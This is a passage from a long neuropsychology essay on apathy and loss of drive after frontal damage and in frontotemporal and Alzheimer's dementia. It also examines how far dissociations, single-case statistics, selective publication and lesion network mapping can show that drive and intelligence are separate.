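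Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues (1994), in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, describe PG, a woman whose brain infection had destroyed much of both prefrontal cortices but left their outer sides relatively spared. She was impulsive at some times and apathetic at others. She had an increased urge to eat and play games, and did nothing else on her own initiative. She was constantly restless and consistently used whatever objects were around her, but she spoke little spontaneously and did not react to things that surprise healthy people.

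PG did surprisingly well on tests of intelligence, spatial ability and frontal function, and Brazzelli and colleagues did not consider her demented. However, she had trouble finding words and remembering events, and the infection had also damaged her temporal lobes, so her behavior cannot be traced to the ventromedial cortex alone. Her case still shows that constant movement and strong appetites can coexist with apathy toward nearly everything else. Brazzelli and colleagues considered whether weak supervisory control could explain the contrast between her test results and her conduct. Such weakness could explain her use of objects, but it less obviously explains why she wanted so little besides food and games.

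## Apathy in frontotemporal dementia and other degenerative diseases

PG's mixture of apathy, restlessness and hunger also occurs in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). Frontotemporal dementia as a whole is the second most common degenerative dementia after Alzheimer's disease, and it typically begins in the fifties or sixties. In the behavioral variant, most of the damage is in the frontal lobes. The damage has no clear edge and keeps spreading, unlike damage from a stroke or an operation.

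Apathy is one of six features doctors look for when diagnosing behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), along with disinhibition, loss of empathy, compulsive habits, changes in eating, and poor executive function. Three of the six are enough for a provisional diagnosis, so a patient can qualify without failing any cognitive test. Totuk and Şahin describe apathy as one of the earliest symptoms, often appearing before disinhibition or repetitive habits. Doctors easily mistake it for depression. About half of people with bvFTD receive a psychiatric diagnosis before anyone recognizes the dementia, according to figures cited in *Longitudinal behavioral and neuropsychiatric changes and their MRI correlates* (Lee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025).

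Apathy also has its own diagnostic criteria. In Totuk and Şahin's summary, a person's goal-directed behavior or thinking must have declined markedly for at least four weeks. The change must affect at least two of three areas (behavior and thinking, emotion, and social life) and interfere with daily life. No other medical, psychiatric or neurological condition should explain it better. Unlike Marin's definition, these criteria cannot exclude everyone with intellectual impairment, because doctors use them for people with dementia and milder cognitive disorders.

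### Three forms of apathy

Levy and Dubois linked each of their three forms of apathy to a different circuit. Palmisano and colleagues summarize this scheme, as do Moretti and Signori in *Neural Correlates for Apathy* (2016).

| Form | What fails | Proposed site of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Feelings no longer guide behavior | Orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum |
| Cognitive | The person cannot work out a plan | Lateral prefrontal cortex, upper caudate |
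| Auto-activation | Thoughts and actions do not start without prompting | Inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides, middle of both thalami, or upper inner prefrontal cortex |

Any of the three could keep the man with the expired passport in his chair, and a relative who rates only how active he is could not tell which one was responsible.

Dividing apathy into three forms makes it harder to ask whether apathy is separate from intelligence, because one of the forms, cognitive apathy, is a failure of thinking. People with cognitive apathy do less because planning has become too difficult, and a test of planning should reveal the problem. Only the other two forms could leave a person's reasoning intact.

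It is also uncertain whether the brain divides motivation this way. According to *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, nobody has shown how the three forms correspond to the systems that produce normal motivation. Reviewers disagree about the circuits. Totuk and Şahin attribute a lack of self-initiated action to the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine cells that supply it, whereas Levy and Dubois linked the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, to emotional apathy. The three forms also often occur together.

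### Seven minutes in a waiting room

Most research on apathy relies on questionnaires, which ask a patient or relative to judge behavior from memory. Levy, Dubois and their colleagues in Paris tried observing behavior directly. For *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* (2019), Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues furnished a hospital room as a staff lounge with a sofa, games, magazines and refreshments. They asked each participant or a caregiver beforehand about the participant's favorite food, drinks, reading and music, and stocked the room to match.

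Fourteen people with bvFTD and 14 healthy people of similar age and education each spent 45 minutes in a room. Six cameras filmed them with their knowledge, and a sensor on the hip recorded their movement. For the first seven minutes, they had no set task, but the researchers encouraged them to make themselves comfortable and use whatever they liked.

The researchers then coded the videos second by second. Walking around or briefly examining an object counted as exploration. Doing one thing for more than ten seconds, such as reading a magazine, generally counted as an activity. Sitting, standing or lying still while apparently doing nothing else counted as inactivity.

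On average, patients were inactive for 28% of the seven minutes, compared with 4% for healthy people. Most patients went straight to a chair or the sofa and stayed still for more than a minute, which no healthy person did. But inactivity among patients ranged from 0% to 88% of the time.

Healthy people explored during the first two minutes and had usually settled into an activity by the last three, whereas patients tended to start out inactive and explore later. Over the full seven minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in total exploration, activity or movement.

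Batrancourt and colleagues considered four explanations for the patients' inactivity:

1. The patients no longer found the things in the room rewarding. Damage to the brain's system for valuing rewards is well documented in bvFTD.
2. The patients still valued the things but could not turn that value into action, as in auto-activation deficit. The disease often damages the inner frontal cortex and the caudate, where strokes can cause the same problem.
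3. The patients could not hold goals and subgoals in mind. The researchers thought this less likely, because healthy people began by exploring what they could see, which takes little planning.
4. The patients misjudged what was socially appropriate and thought they should sit and wait. The researchers doubted this too, since people with bvFTD usually either break social rules or follow instructions too literally, and the instructions here encouraged exploration.

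The researchers concluded that the inactivity was at least partly a form of auto-activation deficit, but the experiment does not rule out a loss of interest. A prompt might have helped to separate the two. Someone who only had trouble starting might have drunk and enjoyed a cup of coffee once it was suggested, while someone who no longer cared for coffee might have left it. Later parts of the session included outside direction, but the published results cover only the first seven minutes.

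Cognitive impairment could also have contributed. The patients averaged 22.9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short dementia screening test, compared with 29.6 for healthy people. They scored 12 out of 18 on a brief set of tests of frontal lobe function, compared with 17.6. People with such scores may need several minutes to make sense of an unfamiliar room, which would also explain why the patients explored late. Patients who made more errors on a test of inhibition explored more, so some of their exploration may have been impulsive.

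The experiment does show why direct observation is useful. Participants also filled in a questionnaire with separate scores for the three forms of apathy. Patients reported more cognitive apathy than healthy people, but almost the same difficulty with initiative (7.9 points out of 24, compared with 7.0). Yet in the room, they were inactive for seven times as long as healthy people. Many people with bvFTD have little insight into their condition, so they may not report the symptom.

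### Apathy without depression

Apathy often occurs without depression in degenerative disease. In *Apathy and Depression Impact on Cognitive Decline*, Oliveri, Gastaldo and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires on both conditions to 53 patients at a clinic in Milan. Thirty had vascular disease, 11 had Parkinson's disease and 12 had mild memory problems that might be early Alzheimer's. Thirteen patients had apathy alone, five had depression alone, 17 had both and 18 had neither.

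These groups may be less distinct than they look, because each depends on a cutoff score. A patient who scores just above the cutoff for apathy and just below the cutoff for depression counts as having apathy alone. Still, a quarter of the patients fell into that group, which is hard to explain if apathy is only a symptom of depression.

Apathy was harder to separate from thinking. Patients with more apathy produced fewer words in fluency tests, had more trouble naming pictures and repeating digits backward, and did worse on frontal tests, with correlations from −0.29 to −0.41. The researchers examined more than a dozen cognitive scores, so one or two of the weaker correlations could be due to chance, but the overall pattern fits the executive problems seen in many apathetic patients.

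### Comparing bvFTD with Alzheimer's disease

Apathy in dementia seems to depend on more than general mental decline. In *Quantity and Quality Matter*, Mariano, Maciel and colleagues (2025) compared 20 people with bvFTD, 19 with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people in Brazil. The two patient groups had been ill for about the same time and did not differ significantly on the MMSE, with median scores of 26 for bvFTD and 24 for Alzheimer's, but caregivers rated the people with bvFTD as more apathetic. If one patient were picked at random from each group, the one with bvFTD would have the higher apathy score about 80% of the time.

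General decline therefore cannot fully explain the difference, but executive decline might. The people with bvFTD typically produced 13 words in a fluency test, compared with 27 for those with Alzheimer's. MMSE scores accounted for 43% of the variation in apathy in the Alzheimer's analysis and about half in the bvFTD analysis. These figures are probably too high, because each analysis included the healthy people, who had high scores and little apathy.

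Apathy was associated with thinning of the right orbitofrontal cortex in bvFTD and of the left entorhinal cortex in Alzheimer's disease. The orbitofrontal cortex helps a person adjust when the value of something changes. The entorhinal cortex is important for memory and is one of the first areas that Alzheimer's damages, so thinning there may reflect how far the disease has advanced and have little to do with motivation. The study did not measure depression, although none of the patients showed typical signs such as guilt or crying during a year of follow-up.

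### Five years with Alzheimer's disease

Showing whether apathy worsens as thinking declines requires repeated measurements. *Associations between apathy and global cognition in a 5‐year follow‐up* (Loukola, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2026) tracked 236 people in Finland who had very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease at the start. Every year, caregivers rated each person's apathy from 0 to 12, and the person took a set of memory, language and drawing tests scored from 0 to 100.

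| Visit | People | Average apathy | Average test score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 236 | 1.5 | 51.6 | −0.01 |
| Year 1 | 198 | 1.9 | 46.9 | −0.11 |
| Year 2 | 168 | 2.3 | 42.1 | −0.20 |
| Year 3 | 132 | 3.0 | 39.5 | −0.13 |
| Year 4 | 85 | 3.5 | 37.8 | −0.14 |
| Year 5 | 74 | 3.6 | 36.8 | −0.41 |

Only the correlations in years 2 and 5 were statistically significant. At the start, apathy did not predict cognitive test scores. But across all visits combined, after adjusting for education and dementia severity, each extra point of apathy was associated with a test score 0.39 points lower. At that rate, the whole range of the apathy scale would correspond to a difference of less than five points out of 100.

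Apathy ratings are much less stable than test scores, which may be why the link appears only when many visits are combined. The correlation between the first and last visits was 0.72 for test scores but only 0.19 for apathy. A caregiver's rating may reflect a bad week or the caregiver's own exhaustion, and combining visits averages out some of this noise. More data can also reveal a link too weak to detect among 70 people.

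Adjusting for severity may have hidden part of the connection between apathy and thinking, because the severity scale includes how much a person still does at home, in hobbies and in the community, and apathy reduces all of these. Even so, the correlations in the early years are too low for apathy and thinking to be measures of the same ability. Many people with mild Alzheimer's evidently lose memory without losing much motivation, which is the opposite of the pattern in auto-activation deficit.

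### Whether apathy predicts dementia

Apathy might also be an early stage of dementia that appears before memory fails. *Apathy, depression, and dementia risk in older adults* (Oh, Lipnicki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten long-term studies from six continents to test this. The 12,646 participants had an average age of 73 and did not have dementia at the start. Over an average of 5.7 years, 1,160 developed it.

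Apathy was very common, at 34.1% overall. It affected 56.6% of people with depression and 18.5% of people without it. It also affected 31.2% of people with normal cognition and 47.8% of those with mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline that falls short of dementia.

The researchers compared apathetic people with others of similar age, sex, education and health. The hazard ratio was 1.17, which means that, at any given time, apathetic people were developing dementia at a rate 17% higher than the others.

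| Group | Hazard ratio for apathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.17 | 1.01–1.34 |
| Normal cognition, no depression | 1.03 | 0.73–1.45 |
| Normal cognition, depression | 1.39 | 0.92–2.10 |
| Mild impairment, no depression | 1.01 | 0.72–1.41 |
| Mild impairment, depression | 1.62 | 1.14–2.31 |

Depression had a somewhat stronger link with dementia than apathy did, with a ratio of 1.36 across all participants. Oh and colleagues concluded that apathy predicts dementia only in people who also have depression and mild cognitive impairment. The table seems to support this, but when they tested directly whether the effect of apathy depended on depression, the result was not significant in any group. The confidence intervals also overlap widely, and the ratio of 1.62 was no longer statistically significant when they left out the largest study, from South Korea.

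The measure of apathy was also crude. Six of the ten studies used three questions from a depression questionnaire, about dropped interests, staying at home and lack of energy. Two unfavorable answers counted as apathy, so an old man could easily qualify just because he had bad knees. Using questions from a depression scale may also explain why apathy mattered most in people with depression.

Nearly a third of people with normal cognition were apathetic by this measure, and most of them did not develop dementia during the study. The study did not find that they developed it clearly more often than people without apathy, which suggests that apathy in old age is not usually the beginning of dementia. However, the study lasted less than six years, which may be too short to see a difference.

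### Carriers of frontotemporal dementia genes

Researchers can better test whether motivation fails first by studying families with inherited frontotemporal dementia. Mutations in three genes, *MAPT*, *GRN* and *C9orf72*, cause about a fifth of all frontotemporal dementia cases. Researchers can follow carriers for years before they become ill and compare them with relatives who did not inherit the mutation.

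Malpetti, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Apathy in presymptomatic genetic frontotemporal dementia predicts cognitive decline*, studied 304 healthy carriers of mutations that cause frontotemporal dementia and 296 relatives. The carriers were 45 years old on average, about 14 years younger than the typical age at which their affected relatives had become ill. Each year for two years, someone who knew the participant well rated their motivation, and the participant took the Digit Symbol test, which involves using a key to match symbols to digits as fast as possible.

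At the start, carriers were slightly more apathetic than their relatives, by 0.3 standard deviations, but did equally well on the Digit Symbol test. Over the next two years, the carriers' apathy rose by about half a standard deviation a year, while their test scores fell by less than a tenth of one. Neither measure changed significantly in the relatives.

These two rates are hard to compare. Healthy people usually show hardly any apathy, so their scores vary little and even a small rise is a large fraction of a standard deviation. The difference in apathy at the start is also uncertain, since it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

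Carriers who were more apathetic at the start later declined faster on the Digit Symbol test, but those with lower test scores did not become significantly more apathetic. Carriers with less tissue in the frontal lobes and cingulate cortex at the start also became apathetic faster. Depression does not seem to explain the apathy, because the two were unrelated among the 43 carriers who had any symptoms of depression.

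This is the best evidence from degenerative disease that motivation can start to fail before thinking does, but it does not prove that the influence runs only from apathy to thinking. The standardized effect of apathy on later test performance was −0.40. The effect of test performance on later apathy was −0.14, which is the direction expected if poor thinking also led to apathy. The researchers did not test whether these two effects differed. The Finnish study suggests that apathy ratings are noisy, which makes a change in apathy harder to predict.

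A smaller Canadian study did not find the same rise. Lee and colleagues followed 33 carriers and 49 relatives for an average of almost eight years, using only assessments made before anyone had dementia. Apathy ratings changed at about the same rate in both groups, while depression scores rose faster in the carriers. However, one of the personality scales counted lack of initiative as an executive problem, along with poor planning and lack of persistence. Scores on this scale rose faster in *C9orf72* carriers, so some loss of drive may have been recorded as an executive problem instead of apathy. With only 33 carriers, the study could also have missed a modest change.

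*Elucidating the Neurobiological Underpinnings of Mild Behavioral Impairment in Tauopathies* describes research in which apathy and disinhibition were the most common first symptoms in carriers who had become ill. Memory problems and reduced fluency were the next most common. This ranks symptoms by how many people had each one first, so it does not mean that an individual carrier becomes apathetic and then forgetful.

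The most detailed attempt to work out the order in which symptoms appear found no clear gap between the two. In *Distinct clinical subtypes of genetic frontotemporal dementia identified using disease progression modelling*, Samra, Bouzigues and colleagues (2026) used doctors' ratings of 45 symptoms in 623 carriers, from those with no symptoms to those with severe dementia. A computer model inferred the most likely sequence of symptoms and sorted the carriers into six patterns.

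Apathy came early in several of these patterns, alongside other symptoms. In the *C9orf72* pattern that most resembles bvFTD, it appeared with irritability, disinhibition, and poor memory, attention and judgment. Judgment and problem-solving were among the first abilities to become severely impaired. In another *C9orf72* pattern, apathy came early with weakness and slowness in the limbs and some memory trouble. These sequences are model estimates based on single visits by different people, and later visits only partly confirmed them. In one small group, fewer than half of the carriers still fitted the same pattern at the next visit.

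### Why intelligence is rarely spared for long

Even if apathy appears before cognitive decline, the gap is short. *An update on genetic frontotemporal dementia* reports that mutation carriers' scores on cognitive tests become abnormal about five years before the expected start of symptoms. *Longitudinal cognitive biomarkers predicting symptom onset in presymptomatic frontotemporal dementia* followed 46 carriers for four years, during which eight became ill. The three with *GRN* mutations declined in attention and executive function, and the five with *MAPT* mutations also declined in language, memory and social understanding.

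In Malpetti and colleagues' study, the carriers also lost tissue over two years in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, the cingulate cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. So apathy may just be the first visible effect of a process that is already harming other abilities. A spouse might notice that someone has stopped calling friends long before a short test can detect slower thinking.

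Apathy could also make thinking worse. A person who gives up work, conversation and hobbies gets less mental exercise, and may put less effort into the tests. Malpetti and colleagues suggest that treating apathy might slow the later decline, but they did not test this. If treatment did slow the decline, apathy would be a cause of it as well as a sign.

The Digit Symbol test is also a poor guide to intelligence, since it depends heavily on speed, including how fast a person can write. A carrier with a normal score might already find new problems harder, and none of these studies gave carriers a test like Raven's matrices. LD's average score on Raven's is stronger evidence because his injury was over before he took the test. In a carrier who is becoming apathetic, the disease is still spreading, so a good score may not last.

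## What a brain lesion can and cannot prove

When a brain injury removes one ability and spares another, psychologists call the pattern a dissociation. An example is a person who starts nothing unprompted but still solves matrix problems. A dissociation can mislead, but it can show whether a task depends on a brain area, while scans of healthy people show only which areas are active during the task. Cipolotti and colleagues point out that language often activates both sides of the brain, although evidence from patients usually places it on the left. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022) argues that inferences from dissociations are sounder than those from brain imaging.

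### One ability lost, another spared

A single dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability but keeps another, may not mean that the two depend on different parts of the mind, though that is the simplest conclusion. One task may just be harder, or more sensitive to damage. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes an example from Tim Shallice's 1988 book on the logic of neuropsychology, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for the two.

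The same could be true of drive and reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both depend on a single supply of mental activation. A healthy brain has 100 units. Answering an examiner's question takes 30, and starting something unprompted takes 70. A patient left with 50 units after a stroke can answer every question but never gets out of the chair unprompted. The patient seems to have lost drive and kept intelligence, but the stroke has only reduced the supply that both depend on. Shallice calls this kind of misleading result a resource artefact.

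Difficulty in the everyday sense probably doesn't explain the most striking cases. Moving a few feet out of the sun is much easier than solving an abstract puzzle, yet people with auto-activation deficit fail at the easier task. But a task can be sensitive to damage without seeming hard. Laplane's theory of an underactive cortex is close to the invented example, since on this theory a prompt briefly makes up for missing activation.

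The example makes a testable prediction. If everything depends on one supply, anyone who has too little for reasoning must also have too little for drive. A person who could no longer reason but was still lively and enterprising would prove it wrong.

### Why two opposite patients are better than one

Two patients with opposite patterns show a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 and required the two patients to have damage in different parts of the brain. Psychologists who study the mind more than the brain have since dropped that requirement.

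The standard example comes from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, a man known as H.M. could repeat six digits in order, which is normal, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. His case alone could not rule out that long-term memory is more easily damaged than short-term memory. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about K.F., who, when given two digits, could repeat only the first, but who learned new material normally. Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". The theory was wrong, and psychologists began to favor models with another route into long-term memory.

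If each patient does better on a different task, that does not prove the tasks depend on separate resources. In the next invented example, both tasks again depend on one resource, but performance on Task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily.

| | Resource destroyed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 30% | 95 | 70 |
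| Patient B | 70% | 10 | 30 |

If Patient A does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and Patient B does the reverse, the results look like a double dissociation. But Patient A may still beat Patient B on both tasks, because Patient B has lost more of a single resource that both tasks use. Shallice showed that a single resource cannot explain the results if A does better than B on one task and B does better than A on the other, as long as losing some of the resource never improves performance. H.M. and K.F. meet this condition.

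People with mild Alzheimer's disease who stay motivated may be the counterpart to the inert patients who reason well, but the Finnish study that followed such people used neither Raven's matrices nor the scale LD's doctors used to rate drive. A strict double dissociation would require the same two measures in both kinds of patient.

### How one system can produce opposite patients

Even a genuine double dissociation does not show that two abilities are wholly separate. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite pattern. The body digests both foods with almost all the same machinery, and only a few chemical details differ. But someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer from these two people that the body has one digestive system for prawns and another for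 peanuts.

Shallice noted that neither task necessarily has a component of its own, since both could use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees. He also described people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the center but not at 15, and another the reverse, even though the cells for both positions belong to one continuous map.

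David Plaut demonstrated the point in 1995 with an artificial neural network that had learned to read words through their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and another set refined it. According to Davies, removing 20% of the first set badly impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the refining connections impaired concrete words more. All the connections helped to process both kinds of word, but Plaut had given the concrete words more features of meaning, so they gained more from refinement.

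Real patients show the same opposition. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's network is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, and damage to each has a different effect, so the double dissociation did reveal a real division in the network, though not one between abstract and concrete words. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly concludes, from damage to a simple electrical system, that even when a system has modules, double dissociations need not reveal what they are.

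Finding one patient who can reason but lacks drive, and another who has drive but cannot reason, would not prove that the brain has separate systems for intelligence and drive. Both abilities could depend on most of the same tissue and differ only in how much they rely on one part of it, such as the cingulate loop.

Dunn and Kirsner raised a more basic objection in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988). They argued that a single process can produce a double dissociation if more of it helps one task and harms the other. For example, if apathy and compulsive behavior are opposite ends of one dopamine scale, a patient at the low end would be apathetic but restrained, and a patient at the high end would be energetic but reckless. Together they would show a perfect double dissociation between drive and restraint, with only one cause. Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject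 in a 2003 article.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association." The two abilities must differ in opposite directions in one comparison, as they do between the two dopamine patients, and in the same direction in another. If dopamine activity were the only cause, nobody could have both less drive and less restraint than someone else. Some Parkinson's patients are both apathetic and impulsive, which suggests that more than one process is involved.

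*Beyond Existence*, a reply by Kadlec and van Rooij, showed that even a reversed association does not prove that the two processes are independent. Suppose one process has strength p and the other always equals −p². If the score on one task is their sum, p − p², it rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task always rises with p, the two scores will rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, even though one process completely determines the other.

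Davies accepts that double dissociations prove nothing by logic alone, but replies that no evidence in science does. The question is which explanation fits best, and a double dissociation can change the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the systems are separate / probability if there is one system)

If other evidence favors a single system by 20 to 1, and a double dissociation is ten times as likely with separate systems, finding one still leaves a single system favored by 2 to 1. Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful if a whole class of theories cannot explain it. One inert patient with sound reasoning is enough to refute the theory that people cannot reason without normal drive, but showing how reasoning and drive are organized takes much more evidence.

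All such arguments also rest on assumptions, of which Davies lists three: the mind has partly independent components, damage removes components without creating new ones, and healthy people's minds are organized in the same way. A patient may also find a new way to do an old task. Habib's professor, who ate and worked because he felt he ought to, may have used a sense of duty in place of some of his lost drive.

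### Comparing one patient with ten healthy people

Before any of this reasoning can begin, researchers have to decide whether a patient's score is abnormal. They often compare it with the scores of a small group of healthy people. The psychologists John Crawford and David Howell published a suitable test in 1998:

t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, and the mean and standard deviation (s) come from n healthy people. Suppose a patient scores 70, and ten healthy people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

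1. The square root of 11/10 is about 1.049.
2. Multiplying this by 15 gives 15.73.
3. The patient is 30 points below the mean, so t = −30 / 15.73 ≈ −1.91.
4. With ten healthy people, there are 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people. The probability of a value this low is about 0.044.

The result is just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but only in a one-tailed test, which in this case tests only for unusually low scores. The test also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating what is normal from just ten people. If the researchers had treated those ten as exactly representative of the whole population, the probability would have been 0.023.

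A claim of "unimpaired" can also be weak evidence that an ability has survived. With the same ten healthy people, the cutoff is about 71, so a patient who scored 72 would count as unimpaired despite being almost two standard deviations below average. A score close to or above average is much better evidence. LD scored 99 on Raven's matrices and the woman with strokes in both thalami scored at the 95th percentile, so both meet that standard. KD's "normal" IQ is harder to judge without a figure.

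Researchers also need to test the difference between a patient's two scores. If the patient with 70 on one test scores 75 on another with the same mean and spread, only the 70 may be significantly low. A careless report might then describe one ability as lost and the other as spared, even though the scores are only five points apart.

Crawford, Howell and Paul Garthwaite devised a test for this, which Crawford and Garthwaite later improved. The original version is the easier one to follow. It first converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the healthy average, and then allows for r, the correlation between the two tests in healthy people:

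t = (z₁ − z₂) / √(2 × (1 − r) × (n + 1) / n)

Suppose the correlation between the tests is 0.6. The patient's z-scores are −2 and −1.67, so t is only −0.36. About seven in ten healthy people would have a gap at least that large in either direction. If the patient had scored 100 on the second test, the gap would be 30 points and t would be −2.13, with a two-tailed probability of about 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual cutoff for significance. With a correlation of 0.8, the same 30-point gap would be clearly significant, with a probability of about 0.015, because healthy people would rarely score so differently on two tests that are so strongly correlated.

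These formulas are hard to apply to drive because healthy people's apathy scores vary little and do not follow the bell curve the formulas assume. If a patient's drive falls by four standard deviations and their reasoning by half of one, that does not show that drive was impaired eight times as much.

### Estimating what the patient used to be like

Few patients took an intelligence test before their injury, though the soldiers in Teuber's study did. A person whose score fell from 125 to 100 has suffered a serious loss, but a comparison with the general population would not reveal it.

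Researchers usually estimate how intelligent a patient was before brain damage from education, occupation or a reading test. Reading tests are useful because patients can often still pronounce familiar but irregular words. Cipolotti and colleagues' patients with frontal damage had an average estimated earlier IQ of 105, compared with 107 for healthy people, so a difference in earlier ability is unlikely to explain the patients' lower matrix scores.

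Estimates of IQ before a brain injury are more accurate for groups than for individuals. If a reading test had a correlation of 0.8 with IQ, the typical error for one person would be 15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 points. Someone with an estimated earlier IQ of 110 could have had a true score anywhere from 92 to 128. If that person now scores 100, they may have lost anywhere from 0 to 28 points.

This uncertainty affects claims about preserved intelligence more than claims about lost drive. Relatives can describe how active someone used to be, and the professor who started work at three in the morning had clearly changed. But his family could not have known how many matrix problems he would once have solved. LD's case is also uncertain, although a kitchen aide with eight years of schooling is less likely than a professor to have fallen from a very high level to average.

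### The patients doctors choose to publish

Doctors write case reports about patients who do nothing all day but get a superior score on an IQ test, and rarely about patients who have become both inactive and slow-witted after a large stroke. Bullinaria observes that the best-known patients are inevitably those with the clearest dissociations.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that drive and reasoning correlate at 0.7 among people with brain injuries, and that 1,000 of these people have drive two standard deviations below average. Their average IQ would be 79, but about 25 of them would still score 100 or more because the correlation is not perfect. If doctors published only those 25 cases, readers would wrongly conclude that severe inertia leaves intelligence untouched.

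Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow found something similar in a neural network that had learned the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs. According to Davies, they damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs survived while performance on irregular verbs fell by at least half. The opposite happened in one copy. The network had no separate routes for the two kinds of verb, yet someone searching the copies could have found a striking double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, an earlier paper that Plunkett coauthored, describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve.

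The chance of a double dissociation was only about 1.3 in a million for a randomly chosen pair of damaged copies. Davies uses this figure to argue that a double dissociation can still count as evidence against a single system. But neurologists notice unusual patients rather than picking them at random, and journals publish these cases from many hospitals over many years. To apply Davies's argument to real patients, researchers would need to know how many ordinary cases went unpublished.

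Plunkett and Bandelow also suggested that the two kinds of failure should occur at more similar rates if there are separate routes than if there is a single route. Case reports cannot test this for drive and reasoning, because they do not show how often either is lost alone. Studies of consecutive patients would be more useful.

Even in a selected sample, one severely inert patient who reasons well is enough to show that reasoning can survive severe inertia, however many other patients lose it. The main risk is that the patient's good score was a fluke. That is unlikely for LD, whose two matrix scores were both near average and came almost two years apart, though his drive had largely recovered by the second test.

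### Damage that scans do not show

Many of the classic patients had carbon monoxide poisoning or a period without oxygen, both of which can harm the whole brain. The globus pallidus is especially vulnerable and often shows the clearest damage on a scan, but other structures may also be damaged, and they may be responsible for the loss of drive. Early CT scans could have missed this other damage, since they missed even some small strokes.

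Teuber suggested that any large enough injury to the cortex might have "a double effect", a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. Widespread damage could add slowness or poor memory to a patient's loss of drive. LD's weak memory, for example, may have been unrelated to the circuits for motivation.

Hidden damage therefore weakens conclusions about location and which deficits belong together. It has much less effect on the claim that reasoning can survive a loss of drive, because extra damage should make reasoning worse. Strokes such as KD's and the professor's are better evidence about location, though people with small strokes may have other diseased blood vessels.

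### When the examiner acts as a backup

In an intelligence test, the examiner supplies the goal and tells the patient when to begin. An inert patient who does well may therefore show a dissociation between prompted and unprompted behavior rather than between reasoning and drive.

Chater illustrates this problem with picking fruit and writing on a blackboard, two activities for which healthy people use their legs and right hand. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but cannot write legibly on the blackboard. A person with injured legs can write on the blackboard from a chair, but cannot pick fruit. The double dissociation arises only because the left hand can substitute for the right in picking fruit, while a chair can substitute for the legs in writing.

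In daily life, solving a difficult problem may depend heavily on the drive to begin and persist. During testing, the examiner may make up for a lack of drive by prompting the patient to start and keep going.

A fairer experiment would vary prompting and difficulty separately. Patients would get easy and hard tasks, and the examiner would prompt them on half of each. If only drive had failed, prompting should restore performance on hard tasks as well as easy ones. If reasoning had failed too, patients should still struggle with the hard tasks when prompted. LD's card-sorting results resemble the second pattern, since he often could not name a rule even when the examiner sorted the cards for him.

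### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Darby and colleagues used lesion network mapping to link 28 cases of akinetic mutism and abulia to the anterior cingulate. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues challenged this method in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026). They reexamined data from several studies and noted that the method produces very similar networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy. Askham reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (2026) that their mathematical analysis suggested any condition would eventually yield nearly the same map.

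A toy model of the brain shows how this could happen. One hub has a connection of 0.6 to every other region, and the other regions have connections of only 0.1 to one another. Damage to regions B, C and D causes depression, and damage to E, F and G causes epilepsy. When researchers average the connections of the damaged regions, the hub scores 0.6 for both illnesses. It stands out both times because of how the healthy brain is wired, so researchers learn nothing about either illness from the result.

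Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method at Harvard, replied that they already guard against this by comparing each condition with others. In the toy brain, subtracting the epilepsy map from the depression map would give the hub a score of zero. They reanalyzed their data, concluded that their maps were specific to each condition, and said the critics had left out this comparison. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same set of healthy connections. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, told Askham that the truth is somewhere between the two positions. Váša also pointed to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's deficits after a stroke.

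The dispute has practical consequences because researchers have published more than 200 papers using the method, and at least seven clinical trials are under way. Fox admitted that the method's developers had never published a clear guide to the necessary checks.

The criticism seriously weakens Darby and colleagues' finding that all 28 lesions were connected to the cingulate, because a well-connected region could produce that result for many illnesses. They had anticipated the objection, noting that earlier studies with the method had often identified regions that are not hubs, and that the precuneus site they identified has relatively few connections. But the precuneus result concerns alien limb syndrome, not the loss of drive.

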